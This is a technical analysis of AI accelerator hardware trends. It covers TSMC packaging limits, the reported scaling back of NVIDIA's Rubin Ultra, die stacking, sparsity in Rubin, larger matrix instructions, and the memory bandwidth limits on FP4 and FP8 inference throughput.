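The 2027 entry and the HBM counts for CoWoS come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, and the wafer-scale HBM count comes from Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). Until 2026, TSMC's CoWoS roadmap stopped at 9.5 reticles.

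The largest interposer on this roadmap grows about 60% a year from 2026 to 2028. NVIDIA's interposers grew about 10% a year between Blackwell and Rubin, according to TweakTown's figures, so the roadmap is a poor guide to the interposer sizes accelerator makers will use.

### What limits the size

Large packages warp because the dies, the interposer and the substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, and the bending increases with the package's width. If a corner lifts, some of the connections under a die don't touch, and the chip fails.

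Yield is a smaller problem so far. TSMC reports yields above 98% for 5.5-reticle packages. If failures rose in proportion to area, a 14-reticle package would have a yield of about 95%, but each failure would waste around ten compute dies and 20 memory stacks. Warping may not increase in proportion to area, however.

Only three square 14-reticle interposers fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, which leaves about half of it unused. TSMC is developing a process, CoPoS, that replaces the wafer with rectangular panels, and a 515 × 510 millimetre panel would hold 16 such interposers. TSMC plans mass production for late 2028 or early 2029, according to 龙, in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议，SemiAnalysis称“英伟达份额正被侵蚀*.

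Each added die increases the package's power draw. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI GPUs not delayed* lists Rubin at up to 1,800 watts. At about 0.7 volts, that requires about 2,600 amperes, and losses in the wiring grow with the square of the current. Ten dies that each drew as much power as one of Rubin's two would need at least 9,000 watts and about 13,000 amperes. Tom's Hardware expects packages of this size to need unusual cooling, such as liquid immersion.

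### What "per GPU" means

Since Blackwell, a GPU has usually meant a package with two dies. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that from Rubin onwards it would count each die as a GPU, so it called the first Rubin rack, which had 72 packages, NVL144. It later went back to counting packages, and the same rack is now the NVL72. The name NVL576 has also changed meaning. In 2025 it stood for one rack of 144 packages with four dies each, and in 2026 for eight racks with 576 packages in all. Even with two dies per package, the second system has twice as much compute silicon as the first.

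Dividing by die area or by power avoids the problem. The table uses the full 858 square millimetres for every compute die, a slight overestimate, and gives dense rates in teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA rates the B200 at up to 1,000 watts, and the Rubin row uses the 1,800 to 2,300 watts assumed earlier.

| GPU | Compute dies | BF16 per mm² | FP8 per mm² | BF16 per watt | FP8 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
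| H100 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| B200 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Rubin | 2 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 |

The B200 is barely faster than the H100 per square millimetre of silicon, because nearly all of its same-format gain came from the second die. Its speed per watt rose more, by a factor of about 1.6, probably in part because each of its dies has a 500-watt power budget, compared with 700 watts for the H100's single die. Spreading work over more silicon can save power, as it does when a processor uses more, slower cores.

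Rubin, by contrast, draws at least 900 watts per die, and its BF16 rate grew by a factor of 1.8 per square millimetre while the rate per watt stayed level or fell. The power limits include memory, so they are only a rough guide to the power of the compute dies. Forecasters should therefore use the figures per area if they expect chip factories to be the bottleneck, and the figures per watt if they expect it to be electricity.

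### The Rubin Ultra case

NVIDIA presented Rubin Ultra in March 2025, and again in March 2026, as its GPU for 2027. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* describes a package with four compute dies, 16 stacks of HBM and 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4. Rubin has two dies, eight stacks and 50 petaFLOP/s. Both rates are with sparsity, and Rubin Ultra's dense rate would be about 70 petaFLOP/s. Both GPUs work out to 25 sparse petaFLOP/s per die, so all of the announced gain came from additional silicon.

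Doubts about the design became public within weeks. On 1 April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report in Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, that factories were still planning for two dies. Four dies would have needed an interposer of 7.5 to 8 reticles, with much lower yield and a high cost. TSMC was then making interposers of 5.5 reticles and planned to make them at 9.5 reticles in 2027, when Rubin Ultra was due to ship.

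On 30 June SemiAnalysis wrote on X that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra in favor of a two-die version with about half the performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* quotes SemiAnalysis as citing "manufacturing execution concerns" and warns that the information is unofficial. The new version would also have eight HBM stacks instead of 16. 龙 cites a more specific cause from another firm, Global Semi Research, which said that with the four dies in a two-by-two square, the substrate bent in several directions and the dies lost contact with it. Some readers on X dismissed the SemiAnalysis post as three-month-old news and accused the firm of bias against NVIDIA.

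After SemiAnalysis also reported that Kyber, the rack meant for Rubin Ultra, had slipped to 2028, an NVIDIA spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) noted that this could refer to the original roadmap or a revised one. Later in July, Jensen Huang denied delays, but he was talking about Vera Rubin, the 2026 platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026). NVIDIA has confirmed that it planned four dies, but neither statement confirms or denies that it dropped them.

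Later reports were about memory. In August, *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) cited three people with direct knowledge who said NVIDIA was testing at least three versions of Rubin Ultra, some with less memory than it had announced, partly because HBM was scarce. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. The two-die design is the more likely outcome, because TrendForce and SemiAnalysis reported it three months apart and the packaging schedule makes it plausible, but the final specification was evidently still undecided.

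NVIDIA might recover some of the loss outside the package. Wccftech relayed a rumour that the company would mount four two-die packages in each server to keep the performance it had announced. Even if that worked for each server, it might not for a whole rack. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe an early Kyber prototype with 72 servers of two GPUs each and a newer one with 36 servers of four. Both have 144 packages, so going from four dies per package to two would reduce a rack from 576 dies to 288.

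The difference is large for a forecast of performance per GPU. The number of compute dies per GPU would have grown 32% a year from the H100 in 2022 to a four-die GPU in 2027. With two dies, it grows 15% a year, and all of that growth came with Blackwell.

### Stacking dies for Feynman

Feynman, NVIDIA's architecture for 2028, will stack GPU dies, which Peddie, in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*, calls a first for NVIDIA's chips. Patel and colleagues list the A16 process, custom HBM, and optical links built into the package as new elements of Feynman.

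TSMC's stacking technology, SoIC, can use hybrid bonding, which presses two dies together so that their copper pads fuse. Signals then travel a few tens of micrometres vertically, when they might otherwise cross a centimetre or more of silicon. With Ho and colleagues' values for current wires and voltages, moving one bit one centimetre takes about 1 picojoule, as much as Rubin uses for 15 to 19 FP4 operations. The energy is proportional to distance, so moving the bit 50 micrometres takes 1/200 as much.

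Hybrid bonding also allows far more connections. The distance between neighbouring pads will shrink from 6 micrometres to 4.5 by 2029, according to Design & Reuse. Pad density varies with the inverse square of that distance, so it will rise from about 28,000 per square millimetre to 49,000. TSMC gives the same 1.8-fold increase for connections between stacked A14 dies compared with stacked N2 dies.

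IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) mentions that SoIC supports both bonding single dies onto a wafer and bonding two whole wafers together. Bonding whole wafers is faster, but it can pair a good die with a bad one. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only 64% of the pairs will. Bonding single dies lets the manufacturer test them first and bond only the good ones.

Heat is the main obstacle to stacking compute dies. Rubin already produces more than 1 watt per square millimetre of compute die. A stack of two such dies would produce more than 2 watts per square millimetre, and the die further from the cooler would have to send its heat through the other one. The die nearer the cooler would have to draw its power through the die below. Tom's Hardware notes that many designs therefore use the bottom die for cache memory, which runs much cooler than arithmetic circuits. AMD does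 this in its processors with 3D V-Cache.

AMD has also sold stacked accelerators since late 2023. Its MI300X has eight compute dies bonded on top of four larger dies that hold cache and input/output circuits, and the 2025 MI355X uses the same arrangement with two larger base dies. Both place all the compute dies in one layer next to the cooler. They show that stacking works for accelerators in volume production, but not whether two layers of dense arithmetic can share one cooler.

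NVIDIA has not explained what it will stack in Feynman. If the lower dies hold only cache, which The Next Platform considers possible, stacking makes room for more arithmetic only by freeing the area that cache would occupy on the compute dies. The Next Platform also expects at least eight compute dies per package, partly because it assumes NVIDIA will use High-NA lithography, a newer method whose exposure field is only 429 square millimetres. Eight dies of that size would have no more total area than four full-size ones. This forecast is speculative, but chipmakers that later move to High-NA would need twice as many dies for the same amount of silicon.

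TSMC is preparing for much more stacking. Its SoIC capacity should reach 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that the target for the end of 2027 has risen to 50,000, partly because of Feynman. TSMC expects CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. But larger packages use up that growth. If the interposer area of every package doubled in a year when capacity grew 80%, TSMC could make 10% fewer packages.

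### Cost per operation

TSMC projects that a package in 2029 could hold 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package from 2024. The projection compares 24 dies in A14 with two dies in N7, so a factor of 12 comes from the number of dies and a factor of 4 from transistor density. This overstates the gain, because NVIDIA was already using a newer process than N7 in 2024. If only one die in each stacked pair does arithmetic, the gain is 24-fold.

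Tom's Hardware estimates that such a package will probably cost about ten times as much as a high-end package from the mid-2020s. With twelve times as many dies, it would cost about a sixth less per die, but the estimate is too rough for that difference to mean much. Any fall in cost per transistor would have to come mostly from higher transistor density, and rising wafer prices may offset much of that saving.

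A larger package saves some money indirectly because it needs fewer links across circuit boards, uses less energy to move data, and lets several dies share one substrate and one cold plate. But a failure late in assembly wastes more good silicon, and the cooling costs more. Unless stacking turns out to be unusually cheap, a forecast of operations per dollar should assume little gain from packaging itself.

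Makers can keep raising performance per GPU by adding dies to the package, as Blackwell did with its second. TSMC's roadmap has room for about ten large compute dies side by side by 2028. These increases come irregularly, however, and Rubin Ultra's planned doubling was dropped a year before it was due. Total computing power is less sensitive to such changes. Commercial Times reported that TSMC's overall wafer starts were unchanged under the two-die plan for Rubin Ultra, so the same silicon would reach customers in more, smaller packages.

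## Sparsity and larger matrix instructions

If number formats stop shrinking at four bits, designers have two other ways to raise the peak rate of a single compute die. The chip can skip some multiplications, or each instruction can do more of them.

### How 2:4 sparsity works

NVIDIA introduced 2:4 sparsity with the A100 in 2020. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6, and the activations they multiply are 2, 1, 3 and 1. The full calculation is

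0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.25

Pruning keeps the two weights with the largest magnitudes, 0.9 and −0.6, and sets the others to zero. The chip stores each kept weight with a two-bit index of its position, here 0 and 3. The matrix unit uses the indices to select the matching activations, 2 and 1, and computes 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 with two multiplications instead of four.

The speedup can't exceed twofold, because the unit always does two of every four multiplications. A group with three zeros still takes up two slots, and only one of the two matrices can be sparse. NVIDIA's description of the method, *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021), reports measured speedups of nearly twofold on the A100 for large eight-bit multiplications.

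The indices take four bits per group in every format, so the storage saving shrinks as the values get narrower (block scales left out):

| Bits per value | Four dense values | Two values and their indices | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 bits | 36 bits | 44% |
| 8 | 32 bits | 20 bits | 38% |
| 4 | 16 bits | 12 bits | 25% |

### Accuracy after pruning

Mishra and colleagues trained each model, pruned it once and then repeated the training with the pruned weights held at zero. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.1% before pruning and 76.2% after retraining, and the language model BERT scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both times. Some small networks lost a point or more until the researchers reordered the weights so that fewer large values shared a group. The method doubles the compute needed for training.

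The best independent evidence for larger language models comes from *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on 250 school mathematics problems. The table gives the share the model solved, with an uncertainty of about six percentage points.

| Format and pattern | Dense | Pruned only | Retrained on 1 billion tokens | Retrained on 13 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
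| FP8, 2:4 | 55% | 3% | 31% | 63% |
| NVFP4, Blackwell's pattern | 46% | 2% | 13% | – |
| NVFP4, 2:4 (simulated) | 46% | 2% | 19% | 52% |

Pruning alone ruined the model, but the longer retraining run restored its accuracy. The two runs also used different data. The 13 billion tokens are about 0.1% of the 15 trillion that Dally lists for Llama 3, so retraining needn't require as much training as Mishra and colleagues' method.

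Blackwell's FP4 circuits use a stricter pattern, which *SharQ* (2026) also describes. They split eight values into four adjacent pairs and keep two whole pairs, so a large value can be lost because its neighbour is small. Rubin's FP4 circuits can keep any two of four values, so the simulated row is a rough guide to what retrained models could do on Rubin.

### Why few developers used it

Ibarra and colleagues write that nobody used 2:4 sparsity for weights because it meant pruning and retraining. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, call adoption minimal. They report that AMD responded by dropping the feature for four-, six- and eight-bit block-scaled formats on its MI355X accelerator to save silicon, and that NVIDIA responded by raising the GB300's dense FP4 rate by 50% while leaving its sparse rate unchanged. This cut the GB300's sparse-to-dense ratio from 2 to 1.33.

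Software support has shrunk too. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, removed its 2:4 code in 2026, and its *What is LLM Compressor?* cites "lack of hardware support and user interest". The factor of 2 that Dally credits to sparsity in his breakdown of past growth therefore raised NVIDIA's stated rates much more than it raised the work developers got done.

Qin's tests suggest another reason, which matters more if formats stop at FP4. While a narrower format was available, switching to it was faster and more accurate than adding sparsity. In normally distributed data, the two values with the smallest magnitudes in each group of four hold 13.2% of the total sum of squares. Deleting them causes a relative error of √0.132, or 36%, however precisely the chip stores the other two. Eight-bit values with 2:4 sparsity take 5 bits per original value, including the indices.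 A dense five-bit integer format takes the same space and has an error of 5.5%.

Once a chip is already using its narrowest format, developers can no longer switch to a narrower one instead of using sparsity. Qin found that adding sparsity at that point made the model's linear layers, which multiply activations by weights, 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. On an H100 in FP8, they ran 1.42 times as fast, and the whole model processed prompts 1.27 times as fast. If formats stop narrowing, sparsity would therefore become more attractive, at least to developers willing to retrain.

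### Rubin's adaptive sparsity

Rubin avoids retraining by pruning activations while the model runs. NVIDIA described the method for attention in July 2026. In attention, one matrix multiplication scores each token against other tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a second matrix multiplication uses those weights to combine information from the tokens. Rubin computes the scores densely and then compresses them to the 2:4 pattern in hardware. Softmax then processes half as many scores, and the second multiplication runs on the sparse circuits. That multiplication outputs a dense matrix, so the rest of the model doesn't have to change.

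The weight lost by dropping the two smallest scores in a group of four depends on how much the scores differ. Softmax gives each score x a weight proportional to eˣ. For scores of 4, 1, 3 and 0, dropping the two smallest removes about 5% of the group's weight. If all four scores are equal, dropping two removes half.

In August NVIDIA extended the claim to the other large multiplications in a language model, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Developers turn the feature on with a software flag, and NVIDIA says most models need no fine-tuning. It also says softmax and the second attention multiplication run about twice as fast. If those two steps and the dense first multiplication each originally took a third of attention's running time, attention as a whole would be 1.5 times as fast.

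NVIDIA, which sells the chip, showed two kinds of evidence about accuracy. In benchmark results for Qwen3.5-395B-A17B, a large language model, sparse scores tracked dense ones. NVIDIA also showed a pair of generated portraits that looked almost identical, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point".

NVIDIA quotes Rubin's FP4 rate as 50 petaFLOP/s with sparsity for inference and 35 petaFLOP/s dense for training. Sparsity therefore raises the rate by a factor of 50 / 35 = 1.43, well below the twofold ceiling. Comparisons between generations often mix sparse and dense rates. vLLM (2026), in a post written with NVIDIA, states that Rubin has five times the FP4 rate of the GB200, but this compares Rubin's sparse rate of 50 with the GB200's dense rate of 10. The ratio is 3.5 between dense rates and 2.5 between sparse rates.

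Forecasts of training should leave out the sparse gain, which NVIDIA doesn't claim for training. Mishra and colleagues explain that the backward pass uses each weight matrix in transposed form, so pruned weights would have to fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns.

### Independent evidence on Rubin's method

In February, Chu and colleagues expected adaptive sparsity to catch on because they understood that it would remove only zeros and so preserve accuracy. They also reported that many engineers were sceptical and that the 50 petaFLOP/s figure might be "purely marketing". The method NVIDIA described in July keeps exactly two of every four values, so it deletes non-zero values from any group that has more than two. Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that discarding half the attention scores might reduce accuracy. They added that CoreWeave's early Rubin results didn't appear to use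 the feature.

Qin's measurements on older GPUs support the attention part of NVIDIA's claim more than the rest. Keeping two of every four attention scores raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 7.23 to 7.29. Pruning the activations that enter the model's linear layers raised it to 14.14. These results come from one small model, and NVIDIA may choose more carefully which layers to prune, but the second result is hard to reconcile with a switch that works on most models without fine-tuning.

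Qin also shows why hardware compression is useful. On an H100, the second attention multiplication ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast with sparse 16-bit scores as with dense ones, but only about 0.4 times as fast once the time to prune the scores in software was included.

The first study of Rubin's sparse FP4 instructions, *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used them to improve accuracy. The researchers, from MIT and the cloud company Nebius, approximate each block of activations as the sum of two 2:4 matrices. The second matrix either fills in values the first left out or corrects the first one's rounding errors. Processing both matrices takes as many multiplications as one dense pass. With simple rounding, this raised the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano's score on a mathematics competition from 79% in dense FP4 to 87%. With AWQ, a better method of rounding the weights,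 the gain was only about one percentage point.

The method was 7–27% slower than dense FP4 on most of the ordinary matrix multiplications tested. At peak rates, two sparse passes should take 2 × 35 / 50 = 1.4 times as long as one dense pass, a larger slowdown than was measured. Something other than arithmetic, such as reading memory, probably limited speed in these tests, so they can't show whether a single sparse pass would be 1.43 times as fast as a dense one, as the peak rates imply.

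The H100 is a rough guide to what Rubin might gain. Its sparse peak rate is 100% above its dense rate, but Qin measured gains of 42% in linear layers and 27% for the whole model. If Rubin achieved the same fractions of its 43% peak gain, linear layers would run about 1.2 times as fast and the whole model about 1.1 times. For inference, a forecaster could reasonably use a speedup range of 1.0 to 1.43 times, with the likely value nearer the bottom. Sparsity can also provide this gain only once, because the chip can't halve the same multiplications again without deleting more of the model's values.

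### What mixture-of-experts models leave to skip

Mixture-of-experts models already skip most of their weights in software. Qwen3.5-395B-A17B uses 17 billion of its 395 billion parameters for each token, so it does about a twenty-third of the computation of a dense model of the same size. This doesn't change the chip's peak rate. Estimates of training compute that count only active parameters already include this reduction, so counting it as hardware progress would count it twice.

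Sparse hardware can still halve some of the work inside the active experts, though Qin's result for linear layers suggests that accuracy is most at risk there. Attention is more promising because choosing fewer experts doesn't reduce its work, which grows with the square of the text's length. Agents that process hundreds of thousands of tokens therefore have the most to gain from sparse attention.

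Ibarra and colleagues report that Feynman, NVIDIA's next architecture, will extend sparsity to data movement, with instructions that avoid unnecessary loads and stores in sparse multiplications. These instructions could bring real speed closer to the sparse peak rate without raising the peak.

### The remaining instruction overhead

The other source of gains is more arithmetic in each instruction. Dally (2021), in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*, compares the fixed overhead of 30 picojoules per instruction with the energy used by the arithmetic in four kinds of instruction on a 45-nanometre process.

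| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four-element dot product | 6 | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 27% | 21% |
| Eight-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 19% | 16% |

Dally's overhead column lists 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are relative to the arithmetic, but the last two fit better as shares of the total. Removing all the overhead of an eight-bit matrix instruction would save 16% if that figure is a share of the total, or 0.16 / 1.16 = 14% if it is relative to the arithmetic.

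At a fixed power limit, saving 14–16% of the energy would allow at most 1.16 to 1.19 times as many operations per second. With the 11% overhead of current GPUs, the maximum is 1.11 times, so little gain remains from reducing this overhead.

### Rubin's doubled K dimension

Rubin's matrix instructions nevertheless became larger. To multiply an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, a chip works through the shared dimension k in steps and adds each step's products to a running total. Rubin has an FP4 instruction that covers 128 elements of k per step, compared with 64 on Blackwell, so a multiplication with k = 256 takes two steps instead of four.

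Lower overhead explains little of the benefit. With Dally's figures for the eight-bit instruction, doubling the arithmetic would spread 30 picojoules over 320 instead of 160, and energy per operation would fall by 8%. The speed comes from extra multipliers that let the tensor core finish the larger step in the same time. Chu and colleagues break down Rubin's dense FP4 gain over the GB200 as follows:

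| Source | Factor | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks, from 160 to 224 | 1.4 | 27% |
| Tensor-core width | 2 | 55% |
| Clock, from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz | 1.25 | 18% |
| Product | 3.5 | |

The K dimension doubled only for FP8 and FP4, which is why BF16 gained much less. NVIDIA used this doubling to give narrow formats more of Rubin's circuitry, so a forecast that already counts that shift shouldn't count the larger K dimension as a separate gain.

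NVIDIA widened the units along k because, when many GPUs share a model, each often computes a smaller piece of the m × n result while k stays large. Widening them along m or n instead would leave multipliers idle more often. NVIDIA says the change also helps matrix multiplications limited by memory or latency, because they need fewer loop steps.

Another doubling would need more area and power for the extra multipliers, and some calculations would be too small to use them all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first attention multiplication has a k of only 128. If it ran in FP4, one Rubin instruction would already cover that dimension, so an instruction twice as long would leave half its multipliers idle.

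## Memory bandwidth when weights stop shrinking

A higher peak arithmetic rate speeds up text generation only if the chip can fetch the model's weights quickly enough. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The weights are far too large for the memory on the compute dies, so the GPU reads them from HBM again at every step. With a single user, it reads each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Training and prompt processing handle thousands of tokens at once, so the GPU uses each weight thousands of times per read, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

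### The limit on steps per second

The time needed to read the weights puts a ceiling on how fast a model can write:

steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter + cached context)

The cached context, measured in bytes, holds intermediate results for the text so far and is harder to store in narrower number formats than the weights are. The table excludes this cache and shows the bound for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

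| Bits stored per weight | Gigabytes read per step | B200, 8 TB/s | Rubin as announced, 22 TB/s | Rubin as revised, 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 | 40 | 110 | 96 |
| 8 | 100 | 80 | 220 | 192 |
| 4.5 (NVFP4) | 56 | 142 | 391 | 341 |
| 3.125 (Rubin's lookup mode) | 39 | – | 563 | 492 |

The 16-bit weights wouldn't fit in one B200, but the ratios are the same when several GPUs share a model. *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that NVIDIA lowered Rubin's bandwidth in September without announcing it. The peak rate and the memory capacity stayed the same.

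On the B200, going from 16-bit weights to NVFP4, which uses 4.5 bits per weight, raises the bound 3.6-fold with no change to the memory. Once weights stop shrinking, only more bandwidth can raise the bound further for a given model.

Rubin's lookup mode is a partial exception because it shrinks weights in storage only. It raises the bound by another factor of 1.44, and its slower FP8 arithmetic does not reduce performance while memory is the limit. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on about four Rubin GPUs instead of six. They caution that 512 weights share one table of eight values, whereas NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every 16 weights, so accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the tables.

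Software can also get more than one token from each step. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them together, reading its weights once. If three tokens per step pass the check on average, 341 steps give about 1,000 tokens.

Real systems serving one user run far below the bandwidth bound. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* examines Z.ai's GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. In NVFP4 the model reads about 21 gigabytes per token, so eight B200s could in theory do 3,047 steps per second. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the fastest result with ordinary software was 181 tokens per second per user, even with speculative decoding. GPUs normally run a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and the delays between them add up. Memory latency, the wait before data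 starts to arrive, also hasn't improved between generations. TileRT, which merges the small programs into one, reached 340 tokens per second on the same task with eight B200s in FP8, less than a quarter of the FP8 bound of about 1,520.

With more users, memory bandwidth predicts speed better. The B200 has 1.67 times the bandwidth of the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, the B200 processed 1.70 times as many tokens as the H200 when both stored weights as four-bit integers and gave each user 26 tokens per second.

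### Operations per byte and batch size

A server can run one step for many requests together, as a batch, and read each weight once for all of them. A weight of b bits takes b/8 bytes to read and needs two operations per request. Reading and arithmetic therefore take equally long when

batch size = operations per byte × b ÷ 16

where operations per byte means the peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth. With a smaller batch, some of the arithmetic circuits wait for data. The table uses dense rates, Epoch AI's 3.3 terabytes per second for the H100, and Rubin's revised bandwidth.

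| GPU | Format | Operations per byte | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 300 | 300 |
| H100 | FP8 | 600 | 300 |
| B200 | BF16 | 281 | 281 |
| B200 | FP8 | 563 | 281 |
| B200 | NVFP4 | 1,125 | 316 |
| Rubin | BF16 | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin | FP8 | 911 | 456 |
| Rubin | NVFP4 | 1,823 | 513 |

ServeTheHome lists NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin GPUs, and these give a similar 1,750 operations per byte in NVFP4.

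From the H100 in FP8 to the B200 in NVFP4, operations per byte nearly doubled. The batch size needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy barely changed, because halving the bits per weight roughly doubled the arithmetic rate and nearly halved the bytes to read. From the B200 to Rubin, the format stays the same, but the FP4 rate rose 3.9-fold and bandwidth only 2.4-fold, so the batch has to be 1.6 times as large. If formats stop at FP4, operators will need more simultaneous requests to use the extra circuits in each future generation, unless bandwidth keeps pace with the peak rate.

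Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. GLM-5 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert handles a thirty-second of the batch. Keeping the experts busy on Rubin would take about 16,000 requests, spread over all the GPUs that share the model. Batching also increases how many weights the GPUs read, because different requests use different experts. If the choices were random and independent, a batch of 32 would use 64% of the experts and a batch of 128 would use 98%. The bound based on active parameters therefore applies only to one request at a time, because the GPUs read nearly the whole model for a large batch.

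### Measured gaps between FP4 and FP8

By the formulas above, going from FP8 to NVFP4 should speed up inference by a factor of 1.8 where reading weights is the limit and 2 where arithmetic is. SemiAnalysis measured much larger gaps between the two formats in its InferenceX benchmark. Its *GLM 5/5.1 · GB200 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* compares throughput per GPU at the same number of tokens per second for each user, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request.

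| Tokens per second for each user | FP4, tokens/s per GPU | FP8, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio | Requests at once, FP4 and FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3,344 | 635 | 5.3 | 462 and 150 |
| 51 | 1,781 | 270 | 6.6 | 145 and 53 |
| 56 | 1,456 | 108 | 13.5 | 111 and 16 |

Software explains part of this. Each format runs in its best available configuration, which may include speculative decoding, and developers may have tuned one format more than the other. The values are also interpolated between test runs. On GB300 GPUs with shorter inputs, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · GB300 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* lists ratios of 2.6, 17.5 and 9.1 as the speed rises, a pattern that is hard to explain physically. The FP4 results are uneven even on their own. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72* lists 1,553 tokens per second per GPU at 50 tokens per second for each user, but 2,865 at 75, even though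 any setup that meets the faster target also meets the slower one.

A better-controlled test is SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*, which runs both formats on B200s with the same software version and the same speculative decoding. Here NVFP4's advantage is 2.41-fold at 25 tokens per second for each user and 3.07-fold at 84. Three of its runs, each with four requests at once, make it possible to separate the format from the number of GPUs:

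| Format | GPUs | Tokens/s per GPU | Tokens/s for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 | 417 | 101 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 579 | 140 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 1,039 | 121 |

Changing only the format from FP8 to NVFP4 increases throughput per GPU by a factor of 1.39. Moving the NVFP4 model to half as many GPUs increases it by another factor of 1.79, but slightly reduces the speed for each user. That second gain comes from memory capacity. Four B200s have 720 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the NVFP4 weights at about 420 gigabytes but slightly too little for the FP8 weights at about 744. Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model also reduces communication at every step.

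Comparing systems at equal speed per user widens the gap further. A slower system has to shrink its batch to maintain that speed, so each read of the weights serves fewer requests. A system's throughput collapses near the top of its speed range, and the ratio of 13.5 comes from a point where FP8 was down to 16 requests. When SemiAnalysis compared only each format's highest throughput on the B200, regardless of speed per user, NVFP4's lead was 2.1-fold.

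The Kimi test shows that even the number of GPUs can be partly a matter of choice. Both formats store weights in about four bits, yet four-bit integers cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much per token as NVFP4 on the same B200s. NVFP4 can use the B200's FP4 circuits, but most of its runs also used four GPUs while the integer runs used eight. SemiAnalysis notes that the integer version would fit on four. When both formats ran on eight GPUs with four requests, the gap was only 1.2-fold.

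Memory capacity can matter as much as bandwidth when the number format doesn't change. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300, which has 50% more memory than the GB200 and the same bandwidth, achieved up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in FP4. The extra memory allowed a configuration that didn't fit on the GB200, though the GB300's higher FP4 rate probably helped too.

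For other models, the gap between FP4 and FP8 can be smaller. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · B200 · Precision Comparison* shows a 1.67-fold gap in one comparison, and its *MiniMax M3 428B · B200 · Precision Comparison* shows a 1.45-fold gap in another. For inference, a forecaster could reasonably value a lost halving of number width at a factor of 1.4 to 3. The GB200 ratios of 5 to 13 mostly reflect how close FP8 was to its limit.

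### Bandwidth and capacity from HBM3 to custom HBM

An HBM stack's bandwidth is its number of data wires times the speed of each wire. HBM4 doubles the number of wires to 2,048 (Sean, 2026, *HBM3E vs HBM4*). The B200 and Rubin each have eight stacks, but the B200 gets about 1 terabyte per second from each HBM3E stack, while Rubin gets 2.4 from each HBM4 stack. Of that 2.4-fold gain, a factor of 2 comes from the added wires and only 1.2 from faster ones, so the next generation can't repeat it without doubling the number of wires again.

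| GPU | Year | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | HBM3 | 80 | 3.3 |
| H200 | 2024 | HBM3E | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | HBM3E | 180 | 8 |
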